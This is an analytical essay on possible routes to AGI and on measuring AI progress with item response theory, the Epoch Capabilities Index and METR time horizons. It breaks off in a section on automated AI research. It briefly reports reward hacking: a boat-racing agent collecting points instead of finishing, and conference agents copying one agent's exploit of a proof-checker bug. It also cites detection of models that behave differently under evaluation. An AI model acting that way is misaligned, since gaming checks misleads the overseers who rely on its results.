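*Charting Multiple Courses to Artificial General Intelligence* (RAND, 2025) challenged the view that AGI would emerge from ever-larger language models. *A World with Smart AI but Not Human-Level AI* (American Enterprise Institute, 2025) summarises RAND's objections: language models were confident when wrong, relied on memorisation, and failed when someone rephrased a simple problem; high-quality text was finite; and the energy needed was becoming too expensive. RAND recommended a portfolio of approaches that also included brain-inspired computing and neural networks with physical laws built in.

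The objection about memorisation has weakened the most, because a model can't have memorised a proof that nobody had found before, such as the one about fluid flow. Developers have partly avoided the shortage of text by moving to reinforcement learning and generated data, although these still need a way to tell good answers from bad ones. The objection about confident errors remains relevant, but Genewein and colleagues observe that newer models have less of a problem with them. The case for a portfolio doesn't depend on any one objection, since even someone who gives scaling a 70% chance of success might want to fund other routes in case it fails.

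In RAND's *What to Expect from AI in 2026* (2026), the researcher William Marcellino was sceptical of language models, calling them powerful but brittle. He said that they had no memory, could not handle symbolic thought or really "do" mathematics, and would always fail as complexity rose. His example was a model that could win gold in a mathematics competition but would also say that a person can be in two places at once by joining a video call. The year's proofs have made the claim about mathematics untenable, however the models produced them. The claim about memory is still right for what a model itself retains between sessions.

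The other verdict came from a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society. According to The Decoder, 24 researchers worked on the panel's report between summer 2024 and spring 2025, and 475 people took part in a survey. Van der Weij noted on the forum LessWrong that 76% of respondents thought scaling up current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to achieve AGI. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, held the same view of language models.

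Respondents were not asked when AGI would arrive, so the 76% is not a forecast that AGI is far away, though it is often read as one. Someone who expected developers to reach AGI in 2028 by adding continual learning to current models could have answered "very unlikely". The answers are evidence against reaching AGI through current approaches alone, but they don't show which other route respondents favoured.

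The sample also matters because about 67% of respondents were academics and 19% worked for companies. The panel's report, AAAI (2025), notes that academics were not developing the leading models because of the models' scale and cost. Academics may therefore have known less about unreleased systems, and may have had a professional interest in approaches that need fewer chips. Company researchers have the opposite interest. Sarma and colleagues also warn that surveys may over-represent people who are optimistic about the field.

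Expert opinion can also change quickly. Between surveys in 2022 and 2023, the median forecast for high-level machine intelligence moved from 2060 to 2047. A poll published in March 2025, before GPT-5, is a poor guide to what the same people would say in late 2026.

### Current models plus a missing component

People keep learning on the job, but a language model's parameters stay fixed once training ends. The model can use anything in its context, the text it can consult at one time, but it loses this when the session ends unless the harness saves it. Continual learning would remove the division between training and use, so the system would keep gaining knowledge and skills from its work without losing those it already had.

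Developers have at least three ways to attempt this. The simplest is for the harness to store notes and search them later. Notes work well for facts, such as a client's preferences, but less well for skills, just as reading about the violin is not enough to learn to play it.

Another option is to make the context long enough to hold the model's whole history. This takes a lot of computation with transformers, the neural networks behind current language models, because they compare each piece of text with the others. Ten times as much text requires about a hundred times as many comparisons. In newer designs such as Mamba, computation grows only in proportion to the length of the text.

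The most ambitious approach is to update the model's parameters during use. The main danger is catastrophic forgetting, in which new learning damages old skills because both depend on the same parameters. Some methods reduce it by protecting the parameters that matter most for earlier tasks.

Genewein and colleagues note that some people use "continual learning" much more broadly, to include any reuse of what earlier systems produced. AI companies already do this when they train new models on the best output of old ones. But this requires a new training run, and it does not let an assistant learn one employer's habits during its first week. Anyone who claims that AI has achieved continual learning should therefore specify which meaning they intend.

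This route assumes the list of missing components is short. According to The Decoder, the AAAI panel found that current systems struggled with long-term planning, couldn't learn continuously, and lacked structured memory of past events and a firm grasp of cause and effect. Genewein and colleagues add robust decision-making in interactive environments to the list. They think some of these additions will be necessary for AGI, and report fairly broad agreement that current methods are insufficient without them.

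The route also assumes that developers can join the new parts to the old ones. For example, an assistant that learns from all its users may learn their mistakes. A month after release, the company that tested it would no longer know exactly how it behaves. Developers might respond by restricting what the assistant can learn, but that would remove some of the benefit.

Khoja and Hiscott were close to this position, since they expected only memory storage to need a breakthrough. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, is less sure. In an interview that Transformer quotes, he said that existing techniques might scale to AGI "with some innovation", but put the chance that one or two big ideas were still missing at roughly 50%. Whether such an idea would count as a new component or a new paradigm depends on how much of the current system it kept.

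Reasoning is an encouraging precedent. In 2024, developers trained existing language models to produce long chains of reasoning, which rapidly reduced a serious weakness without a new architecture. Memory may be harder. Researchers have worked on catastrophic forgetting for years, yet Genewein and colleagues still describe the leading models of 2026 as having frozen parameters. Developers may be close to an unpublished solution, but outsiders have no good way to tell.

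The list of gaps may also be incomplete, because some faults could come from training on a fixed dataset. Text rarely states how uncertain its claims are, which may be one reason models invent facts. Records of people's actions also leave out much of what those people knew, so a model that imitates those actions can draw false conclusions about what they cause. Adding memory would not correct either fault. Both are less severe in newer models, and Genewein and colleagues leave open whether they are fundamental.

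If developers built a model that reliably remembered months of work and it still failed at month-long projects for some new reason, that would be strong evidence against this route. One such failure might mean only that two capabilities were missing instead of one. But if every repair exposed another equally serious gap, the claim that only a few capabilities are missing would no longer be credible.

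### A new paradigm

Several well-funded groups think that current methods will meet a barrier that additions can't remove. They disagree about what the barrier is.

LeCun thinks that language models lack an adequate world model, an internal account of how things behave and what an action will cause. His alternative, the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture, compresses what it observes and predicts the compressed version rather than every word or pixel. If a cup falls off a table, it would help to predict that the cup will break, but not the shape of every fragment. *Transformer* reports that a robot using one version of the system moved unfamiliar objects on command. LeCun's company, AMI Labs, has raised over $1 billion with no plans to generate revenue.

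David Silver, who led reinforcement learning research at DeepMind, wants systems to learn from experience instead of human data. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without human games, and beat Stockfish, a leading chess program. Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, raised over $1 billion in April 2026 to extend the approach. It is harder to apply this approach to most work, which lacks the fixed rules and obvious winner of chess. In an early OpenAI experiment, agents in a boat-racing game learned to circle and collect points instead of finishing the race.

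Researchers in embodied AI think a system needs to act in a physical environment. AAAI's chapter on the subject argues that text leaves out the everyday knowledge its readers already share, and that watching video can't teach an agent how to act. An agent that acts can test its beliefs about causes and revise them. But the chapter calls embodiment sufficient and "not strictly necessary" for this ability, and simulated worlds might also provide the experience. Only 31% of the survey's respondents answered the questions on embodied AI. Of these, 75% thought embodiment was important for the future of AI research, but only 20% thought robots were essential to embodied AI research.

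A smaller group combines language models with symbolic AI, the older approach of representing knowledge as explicit concepts and rules. Yuan Cao, formerly of DeepMind, compares a language model to a dense net that always has some holes. His company, Unreasonable Labs, wants to give models a graph of concepts that can change after training. The company says its system designed a strong, light and flexible sheet modelled on a butterfly's wing. When two people at Transformer gave the same problem to Claude Opus 4.8, it produced designs that they thought looked similar. They are not engineers, but the comparison suggests this example did not require a new paradigm.

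The strongest evidence for a barrier is how much experience AI needs. The Transformer article describes a person who learned to drive in little more than 50 supervised hours. Waymo's driverless cars have covered more than 200 million miles, which at an average of 25 miles an hour is about 8 million hours, or 160,000 times as long. This comparison overstates the gap because the person had already spent years learning to see and move, and because Waymo's cars keep adding miles after they can drive, but the gap is probably too large for these factors to explain.

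The evidence on world models is mixed. Researchers trained a small language model on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without showing it the board or the rules. It formed an internal representation of the board and used this to choose moves. In a later study, models learned to predict driving directions in New York almost perfectly, but their internal maps contained impossible streets. Good predictions therefore don't guarantee that a model has learned the structure behind its data.

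Genewein and colleagues describe a more general "abstraction barrier". They imagine a modern model trained on as much text as today's models, but the only science in that text is from before Newton. They doubt it could reason its way to general relativity without concepts such as universal gravitation or the methods of calculus. If they are right, high scores may show that a model has mastered existing human concepts, but not that it can form new ones. This is a stronger objection to superintelligence than to AGI, because few people invent basic scientific concepts, and developing them took many people a very long time. Genewein and colleagues accept that a system might reach AGI before the barrier stopped it.

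The new approaches are also far behind. Oliver Cameron, who runs a company that builds them, compared current world models to GPT-2, OpenAI's language model from 2019. Google's Genie 3 generates interactive worlds that last only a few minutes. But OpenAI has hired Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the transformer, to study new architectures, so even a company committed to scaling is looking at alternatives.

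Forecasters can only assign a probability to the arrival of an idea that nobody has had, because they have no trend to extrapolate. If the necessary idea had a 10% chance of appearing each year, the wait would have a 50% chance of exceeding about six and a half years and a 12% chance of exceeding 20. Developing the idea would then take more time. ChatGPT was released five years after the transformer was invented in 2017.

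The failure of these companies would be weak evidence against the route, since they might simply run out of money. An improved language model learning an unfamiliar practical skill from about as much experience as a person needs would be much stronger evidence against it, because that would remove the main reason for believing in the barrier.

### Many models working together

AGI might consist of many models, tools and procedures, none of them general alone, just as no single employee can do everything that a hospital does. Fletcher and Khan (2026), in *Pathways to AGI*, argue that we should ask which combination of models, tools, institutions and incentives could produce general intelligence, rather than which model is smartest. *Agentic AI System Is a Foreseeable Pathway to AGI* also argues for systems of agents, on the grounds that enlarging a single model brings diminishing returns.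 That argument is incomplete, because diminishing returns still allow steady progress as long as compute grows exponentially.

A group of agents can outperform its members by having them check each other's work. Suppose a task has 30 steps and an agent gets each one right 98% of the time. It will complete the task correctly about 55% of the time. If a second agent catches and corrects three-quarters of the errors, each step becomes 99.5% reliable and the success rate rises to 86%. But a checker that tends to make the same mistakes as the first agent might catch none of them. This is a serious problem because many groups consist of copies of one model with different instructions.

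Genewein and colleagues identify parallel work and specialisation as the two main sources of strength in human organisations. In today's groups of AI agents, the gains often come from parallel work, because the specialisation is superficial. It is an open question whether copies of one model can achieve more together through real specialisation. This route assumes that they can, or that developers will combine sufficiently different models. It also assumes that people can divide the work into manageable parts, and that the effort of coordinating the agents won't cancel out the gains.

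A company that uses AI is already generally intelligent if its human staff count as part of the system. A claim to AGI must therefore exclude people from the work or state what they still do. Fletcher and Khan describe a suitable endpoint for AGI, which Ben Mann of Anthropic favours. An AI agent passes the "Economic Turing Test" for a job if it does the job and the employer then hires it without knowing it is an AI. "Transformative AI" arrives when AI can pass this test for half of all jobs, weighted by pay. The test applies whether the agent is one model or many.

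The best argument for the route is that human institutions, such as research institutes, solve problems that no member could solve alone. The evidence from AI is less favourable. In April 2026 Cotra still expected teams of AI agents working without people to get stuck within weeks.

Groups can also spread bad methods quickly. Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment in which agents had to prove increasingly hard conjectures at a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and others soon copied it. Some agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott, but they could not stop the cheating. The experimenters thought that rules allowing agents to punish cheats or call for help could have contained the problem. If they are right, institutions matter as much as Fletcher and Khan suggest,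 and developers have not yet built good ones.

The best test would compare a group of models with a single model that has the same tools and total computing power. If the single model did as well across a wide range of long projects, organising models into a group would add little to the model's own abilities. Without that control, a group's high score may show only that it used more computing power on each problem.

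### Aguirre's table

Few people have said which route they expect to supply which ability. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist, did so in his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*. A table in the chapter *At the threshold* lists 15 capabilities in which AI was below human experts. For each one, he estimated the chance that human-level performance would come from scaling current techniques, from combining them with other known techniques, or from new ones. The first two columns correspond roughly to more of the same and to a missing component that researchers already know how to build. The third covers new paradigms and any component that has yet to be invented. The table has no column for many models working together.

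| Capability | Scaling | Known techniques | New techniques | Position by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 95% | 5% | 5% | AI proved a new result about the equations of fluid flow |
| Flexible problem-solving | 15% | 75% | 10% | The best ARC-AGI-3 score rose from under 1% to 63%, or almost 100% with a new harness |
| Planning | 10% | 85% | 5% | Much better, but often unreliable on long tasks |
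| Agency | 5% | 90% | 5% | Agents run errands and rewrite large programs |
| Learning and memory | 5% | 80% | 15% | Parameters stay fixed after training, and notes partly compensate |
| World models | 20% | 50% | 30% | Generated worlds last minutes, and evidence about internal models is mixed |
| Embodied intelligence | 5% | 85% | 10% | Driverless cars work in some cities but have no general physical skill |
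| Originality | 50% | 40% | 10% | New proofs and algorithms, but people dispute whether AI can form new concepts |

Aguirre gives known techniques the highest figure for 11 of the 15 capabilities. He gives new techniques the highest figure only for sentience, at 85%, and he does not think AI needs sentience to advance AI development. He concluded that developers were on track for broadly above-human intelligence without new ideas.

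Although the table started from models of mid-2024, Aguirre revised the row for reasoning after reasoning models had appeared, when he considered the problem essentially solved, so the row is not an impressive prediction. (Its figures also add up to 105%.) The row also shows that a technique can move from one column to another. Training models on long chains of reasoning was an addition to the systems of mid-2024, so it could have counted as a known technique. Once it became standard, doing more of it counted as scaling.

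The rows for agency and flexible problem-solving are better tests. Harnesses and reinforcement learning have done much to turn models into agents, as Aguirre expected. For flexible problem-solving, the new harness is clearly a known technique, but the rise to 63% without it could reflect larger training runs, better training methods or both, so the score does not show which column explains it. The rows for memory and world models remain undecided, and their figures for new techniques are among the higher ones in the table.

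Combining the rows gives less reason for confidence than reading them separately. Suppose AGI needs all the capabilities except sentience. Scaling alone then has at most a 5% chance of supplying them all, no matter how they depend on one another, because it has only a 5% chance of supplying memory. The chance that AGI needs no new technique is at most 70%, because world models have a 30% chance of needing one. If the 14 capabilities were independent, that chance would be only about 14%. Aguirre says they are not, and that improvements tend to come together, so a figure between 14% and 70% is reasonable. His optimism therefore depends on strong links between the capabilities, or on AGI not needing the whole list.

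The table also has no dates or pass marks. The three figures for each capability leave no room for failure, so they describe how AI would reach human level, not whether or when it will. A forecaster would have to add a rate for each column and a test for each row. Still, someone who disagrees with Aguirre can dispute a particular number, which is seldom possible with a general claim that scaling will or won't be enough.

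### Where the routes overlap

An advance such as continual learning can fit several routes, depending on how it is achieved. A much longer context extends current methods, while a method for updating parameters during use adds a missing component. A system that learned almost everything through such updates, with little human data, would be close to Silver's new paradigm. If a thousand agents shared one store of notes, the memory would belong to the group, which fits a multi-agent route. Two forecasters could therefore accept the same announcement about continual learning and each count it as a success for a different route.

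*AGI Will Arrive in Three Ways*, from the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American policy organisation, lists scaling and new approaches to particular functions as separate ways to AGI. But SCSP expects the new approaches to combine with language models and support further scaling. New paradigms would probably need scaling too. For example, companies that build world models are short of first-person video of ordinary tasks, so some start-ups pay people to film themselves cooking and doing laundry.

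Forecasters can distinguish the routes by classifying each pathway according to the most novel component it requires. If AGI needs larger models, better harnesses and one new architecture, the pathway belongs to the new-paradigm route, even if scaling provides most of the improvement. Forecasters also need to set a cutoff date for which methods count as current. Otherwise they could count any later method that works as current, and the claim that current methods are enough could never be proved wrong.

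The chances of success for different routes also can't simply be added. Suppose one route has a 50% chance of producing AGI by a certain date and another has a 30% chance. If they are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 65%. If both need the same chips and investors, they may fail together, and that chance could be as low as 50%. Genewein and colleagues expect researchers to pursue new paradigms more intensely if scaling reaches a ceiling. In that case, one route would be more likely to succeed when the other failed, and the chance that at least one succeeds could approach 80%.

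## From a test score to a position on the route

To track progress along any route to AGI, forecasters need to know what test scores to expect from a system with given abilities. The best-developed measurement models for AI come from educational testing, where examiners often have to compare students who took different tests. These models can place AI systems on a common scale of ability, but forecasters must still decide where AGI lies on that scale and whether one scale is enough.

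### Ability, difficulty and the chance of success

Item response theory explains test results with two kinds of number: the ability of the test-taker and the difficulty of each question. Both are on the same scale, and the chance of a correct answer depends on the difference between them:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(ability − difficulty)))

When a system's ability equals a question's difficulty, it has a 50% chance of answering correctly. The slope, a, determines how fast that chance changes as ability rises above or falls below the difficulty. If a is 1, a system two units above the difficulty has an 88% chance, and a system two units below it has a 12% chance.

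The expected score on a test is the average of these chances. Suppose a test has three questions, with difficulties of 0, 2 and 4. A system with an ability of 2 has chances of 88%, 50% and 12%, so its expected score is 50%. Researchers usually work in the other direction, starting with the answers and looking for the abilities and difficulties that would make those answers most probable.

Answers to individual questions can also show when a system departs from the expected pattern. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) applied the theory to answers from up to 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks containing 5,067 questions in total. It used unexpected patterns to detect models that behaved differently under evaluation and models that a company had changed without renaming them.

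*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) sets out two assumptions that the theory normally makes. The first is that a single underlying ability drives most of the results, and the second is that answers are independent of each other once we know the model's ability and each question's difficulty. AI benchmarks can easily violate the second assumption. If ten questions all require the same programming library, a model that knows the library may get all ten right, and the ten answers give little more information than one.

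Repeating a question doesn't help much either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) examined sets of repeated attempts by AI systems at software tasks. In 83% of the sets, the attempts all succeeded or all failed, compared with the roughly 60% expected if the attempts had been independent.

### Joining tests that different models took

No single benchmark suits every model. GPT-2 and GPT-4 would both score zero on the hardest mathematics problems, and all recent models would get nearly full marks on an easy test. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets around this by combining many benchmarks (41, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*). The ECI treats each benchmark as one question, with a difficulty and a slope, and uses the expected score in place of the chance of success.

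For example, suppose two tests, X and Y, both have a slope of 0.1. Model A scores 50% on X and 27% on Y, which puts Y 10 points above X in difficulty. Model B has never taken X, but it scores 73% on Y. That puts B 10 points above Y, and therefore 20 points above X, so the formula predicts that B would score 88% on X. A chain of such overlaps can connect an old model to a new one even if they have no test in common.

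*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. The method estimates all the abilities, difficulties and slopes at once, without using release dates or computing power. The current version, described in Epoch AI's *Methodology*, gives a 90% interval for each model's ability. A model must have at least four scores between 10% and 90% to be included, because scores near either end carry little information about ability.

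The units of the index are arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, but adding 100 to every ability and every difficulty would leave the predictions unchanged. An ECI of 150 is therefore meaningful only relative to other models and tests, and no point on the scale marks AGI. A forecaster could add an AGI point by stating what an AGI would score on each benchmark. Human scores would be a natural guide, but some tasks are trivial for people and hard for AI, so one ranking of tests by difficulty may not fit both.

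### Why steady progress can look like a jump

The formula traces an S-curve. Scores stay near zero while a test is far too hard, climb quickly when ability is close to the test's difficulty, and level off near 100%. Epoch AI gives two benchmarks almost the same difficulty (145.4) but very different slopes: 0.08 for WeirdML, which tests machine-learning programming on unusual problems, and 0.21 for ARC-AGI, the predecessor of ARC-AGI-2. If the ability of the best model rose by 15 points every year, the expected scores would be:

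| Year | Ability (ECI) | WeirdML | ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 115 | 8% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 130 | 23% | 4% |
| 3 | 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 4 | 160 | 76% | 96% |

Someone who followed only ARC-AGI would see almost no progress between the first two years and then a jump of 44 percentage points, though ability rose by the same amount each time. How steeply a score rises with ability depends on how much the questions vary in difficulty. When they are all about equally hard, a system that can answer one will soon be able to answer nearly all of them.

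A rise from 5% to 95% takes 28 ECI points on a test as steep as ARC-AGI and 74 on one as shallow as WeirdML. For comparison, the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 is 20 points. The starting score matters too. On ARC-AGI, going from 45% to 55% takes two points, but going from 89% to 99% takes twelve. A forecaster should therefore check whether scores also rose on tests with shallower slopes, as they should if the jump reflects a leap in general ability.

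A straight line on the ECI doesn't prove steady progress either. Ho and colleagues found that the ability of the leading models rose by about 0.55 units a year on their original scale. Under their formula for converting those units into the length of software task a model can complete, the same trend is a 7.6-fold increase every year. Progress is therefore linear on one scale and exponential on the other. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that AI capability has no scale like Celsius, where one unit always means the same amount of change. If he is right, forecasters can often say which of two models is better, but claims that progress is speeding up depend partly on their choice of scale.

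### METR's time horizon

METR avoids abstract units by measuring difficulty in human working time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced the method, defines the 50% time horizon as the length of task, for people, that an AI completes half the time. METR estimates it in four steps:

1. Skilled professionals attempt each task, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For 29% of the tasks in the 2026 suite, it had too few valid results and used an expert's figure instead.
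2. An AI agent attempts the same tasks, typically six times each, and software grades the results.
3. METR fits a logistic curve in which the chance of success falls as the logarithm of human time rises.
4. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. The 80% horizon is the length at which it crosses 80%.

This is item response theory with the logarithm of human time in place of difficulty. A simple version of the curve is

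P = 1 / (1 + exp(−log₂(h/t)))

where h is the 50% horizon and t is the length of the task. For a system with a horizon of four hours, a one-hour task gives log₂(4/1) = 2, and so a success rate of about 88%.

| Task length for a person | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 98% |
| 1 hour | 88% |
| 2 hours | 73% |
| 4 hours | 50% |
| 8 hours | 27% |
| 16 hours | 12% |

An 80% chance means odds of four to one, so log₂(h/t) must equal the natural logarithm of 4, or about 1.39. The 80% horizon is therefore 4 / 2^1.39, or about 1.5 hours. The 99% horizon is about ten minutes.

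Real curves can be shallower. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025, on LessWrong) quotes METR's horizons for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. The ratio is about 5.5, compared with 2.6 in the example. With a curve of that shape, a system with a 50% horizon of four hours would succeed on about 76% of one-hour tasks and 24% of 16-hour tasks, and its 80% horizon would be 44 minutes. The 50% horizon alone is therefore a poor guide to how reliable a system is.

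The name also invites misunderstandings, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tries to correct several of them. The horizon measures difficulty, not how long an AI works, since agents usually finish several times faster than people. The human times are those of a capable newcomer, such as a freelancer, who doesn't know the project. And a 50% success rate doesn't mean that the AI has an even chance on every task. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest, so something other than length clearly makes tasks hard for AI.

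### The figures for 2026

In January, METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228, and the number that take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. The upper limit of the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. The estimates soon lost much of this added precision as models improved. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Opus 4.5, released two and a half months earlier, had a horizon of about five hours. Cotra had predicted in January that the best horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, and by March she thought her forecasts were much too conservative.

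In May, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. No task in the suite takes a person more than 30 hours. If a system succeeds on most of the longest tasks, the data do not show where its success rate would fall to 50%, so the estimate depends on the assumed shape of the curve.

Kinniment and colleagues published a major update in November, which Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports AI Models Lag on Judgment-Heavy Tasks* (2026) summarises. METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially. Models did less well on work that requires judgement, such as scoring philosophical arguments. METR's researchers also graded new AI evaluations that models had designed, and considered none of them useful. The best recent models, such as Opus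 5.5, were nevertheless "borderline above the bar" on these design tasks, whereas models a year earlier had been clearly below it.

The growth rate of time horizons is more certain than their length. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a plausible systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If every task takes people twice as long as METR estimates, every horizon doubles but the growth rate stays the same. The growth rate could still be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled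 people, whose times would understate how hard those tasks were.

A small number of tasks can also distort the curve. *How to game the METR plot* notes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on roughly 60% of tasks that took people one to two hours, yet its 50% horizon was only 59 minutes because it failed every task that took two to four hours, which pulled the whole curve down. METR (2026) acknowledges that its choice of tasks often makes a horizon uncertain by a factor of two in either direction.

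Nguyen and Fithian found a more basic problem with the scale. They let the data determine how difficulty for AI rises with the time a task takes people, instead of assuming a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Difficulty hardly rose between two and 30 minutes. An increase in the horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier to achieve than one from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold. Their curve predicted results on unseen groups of tasks better than METR's method did. Anyone who extrapolates the horizon to the automation of coding assumes that there is no other flat stretch, and no steep one, among tasks that take people weeks, but nobody knows whether that is true.

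### Where the link breaks

Even a good statistical model depends on construct validity, meaning that the test measures the ability it is supposed to measure. A score may not reflect that ability if the test has become too easy, its questions have leaked, its grading is faulty, or its tasks are unlike the work they represent.

FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems from Epoch AI, became too easy in 14 months. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that the best score was about 5% at launch in July 2025, and that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version in September 2026. Epoch AI finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, so this was at the fast end of the normal range. The rise is strong evidence that AI became much better at problems of this kind, but the test can now give only a lower limit on ability.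 With a slope of 0.2, a system 20 points above a test's difficulty would score 98.2%, and one 40 points above would score almost 100%. On a 50-question test, they would differ by less than one question, though the 20-point gap in ability is as large as the one between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

New, very hard tests have the opposite problem. Ho and colleagues warned in 2025 that they had probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because nearly all the scores were close to zero. A forecaster who took those estimates literally would have predicted too late a date for saturation.

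SWE-bench Verified shows what leaks and faulty grading can do. It asks models to fix problems in real open-source software and runs automated tests on the results. In February 2026, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), OpenAI said that the benchmark had lost its value. Models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. Leaks raise the lowest score a system can get, and faulty grading lowers the highest score it can earn honestly:

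P = c + (d − c) / (1 + exp(−a(ability − difficulty)))

Suppose models have memorised the answers to 10% of the problems, and on another 10% the graders reject every correct solution except the one they expected. Then c is 10% and d is 90%. A system that can't solve any of the problems still scores 10%, and a perfect one scores 90%. A system that really solves half of them scores 50%, so the two faults cancel out and don't show in the score. Above 90%, a higher score suggests that the model has memorised or guessed the solutions the graders expected, and is no longer a sign of greater skill.

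Code can also pass a fair test and still be unacceptable. It may be hard to maintain, break a project's conventions, or solve the wrong problem. The coding company Cognition therefore designed FrontierCode 2.0 to grade whether a project's maintainer would merge the change, and introduced it in a post of the same name in October 2026. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic reported a score of 49.1% for Fable 5.2, the best in its comparison. METR has also found that the performance of AI agents drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole instead of relying on automated checks.

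FrontierCode still tests one change at a time, which is only part of a programmer's job. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's index, met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes a much larger claim. He used ECI scores to estimate that the best model in September 2026 would have an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours on METR's tasks. That is 133 times the figure from OpenAI's published data on its internal work and 177 times the figure from Google's, which implies horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes on that work. When he compared the same models on both measures, the ratios fell to 33 and 41.

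Those ratios are still very large, but they may exaggerate the models' weakness, because some real tasks are impossible or too vague for anyone to complete. If 15% of tasks are impossible, a system must succeed on 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. In the four-hour example, this would cut the 80% horizon from about 92 minutes to 35. If more than 20% were impossible, no system could have an 80% horizon. Impossible tasks could therefore explain part of the gap, but they would explain all of it only if their share were close to 20%. Naam's figures support METR's own advice not to use the software horizon as a measure of all work. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable tasks.

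### One ability or many?

The ECI reduces each AI model to a single number. If that number explained nearly everything, sub-skill models would become much simpler, because forecasters would need only one rate of progress instead of one for each sub-skill. Each sub-skill would have a difficulty on the common scale, and AI would acquire it when general ability rose far enough. Suppose that the best system is at 150 and gains 15 points a year, and that the last three sub-skills AGI needs have difficulties of 160, 170 and 200. If reaching a sub-skill's difficulty were enough, AGI would arrive in three years and four months, when ability reached 200.

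There is good evidence for a strong common factor. In the data Ho and colleagues used, one number per model explained on average 71% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 25 results, and 81% on those with more than 40. It also explained 85% of the variation in the logarithms of METR's horizons, compared with a median of 62% for single benchmarks. Nguyen and Fithian's October 2026 work supports the same conclusion within software. They estimated a single ability for each system from its results on all 228 tasks, and after rescaling, these abilities almost exactly matched METR's horizons.

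These correlations are less informative than they look, because the models come from several years in which almost every score rose. A stricter test would compare models that were released at about the same time and used similar amounts of computing power, since the differences between them are easier to see. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than their general ability predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, a test that uses images. Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. The companies had probably concentrated on different skills.

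Progress over time is also uneven. Epoch AI found that the recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers, and warned that it might not extend to other work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the time horizon to fields such as self-driving and computer use, and found similar exponential trends at different levels. For video-understanding tasks, how long a task takes humans was a poor predictor of whether AI would succeed. Nguyen and Fithian also cite a 2026 study that found only a weak relation between human time and AI success across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. A single difficulty scale might still work in such fields, but human time would be the wrong way to measure difficulty.

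Long-term memory is the clearest problem for a single-factor forecast. On Ho and colleagues' original scale, ability rose from 1.60 for GPT-4 to 2.65 for GPT-5, yet Hendrycks and colleagues scored both models at zero for storing new memories. The ECI, like factor analysis of human test results, can't measure an ability that doesn't vary among the test-takers. A single factor could therefore account for every difference among today's models and still omit the ability that determines when AGI arrives.

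A sensible compromise is to write each ability as a general part plus a specific part:

abilityᵢ = g + sᵢ

Here g is the level of ability common to a model's sub-skills, and sᵢ is how far the model is above or below that level in sub-skill i. The trend in g, corrected for each company's specialities, may be a reasonable guide to future scores in coding and mathematics. For memory and work that requires judgement, forecasters need separate tests that can detect small improvements before a system is fully competent. Until such tests exist, using the ECI to set the rate of progress in a sub-skill model requires assuming that the missing abilities will start to improve along with the rest.

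## A complete example: automated AI research as the middle of the route

Some forecasters expect AI to first become good enough at AI research to speed up the work of giving it the other abilities it lacks, such as lasting memory. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Eli Lifland and former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, has built the most explicit models of this route.

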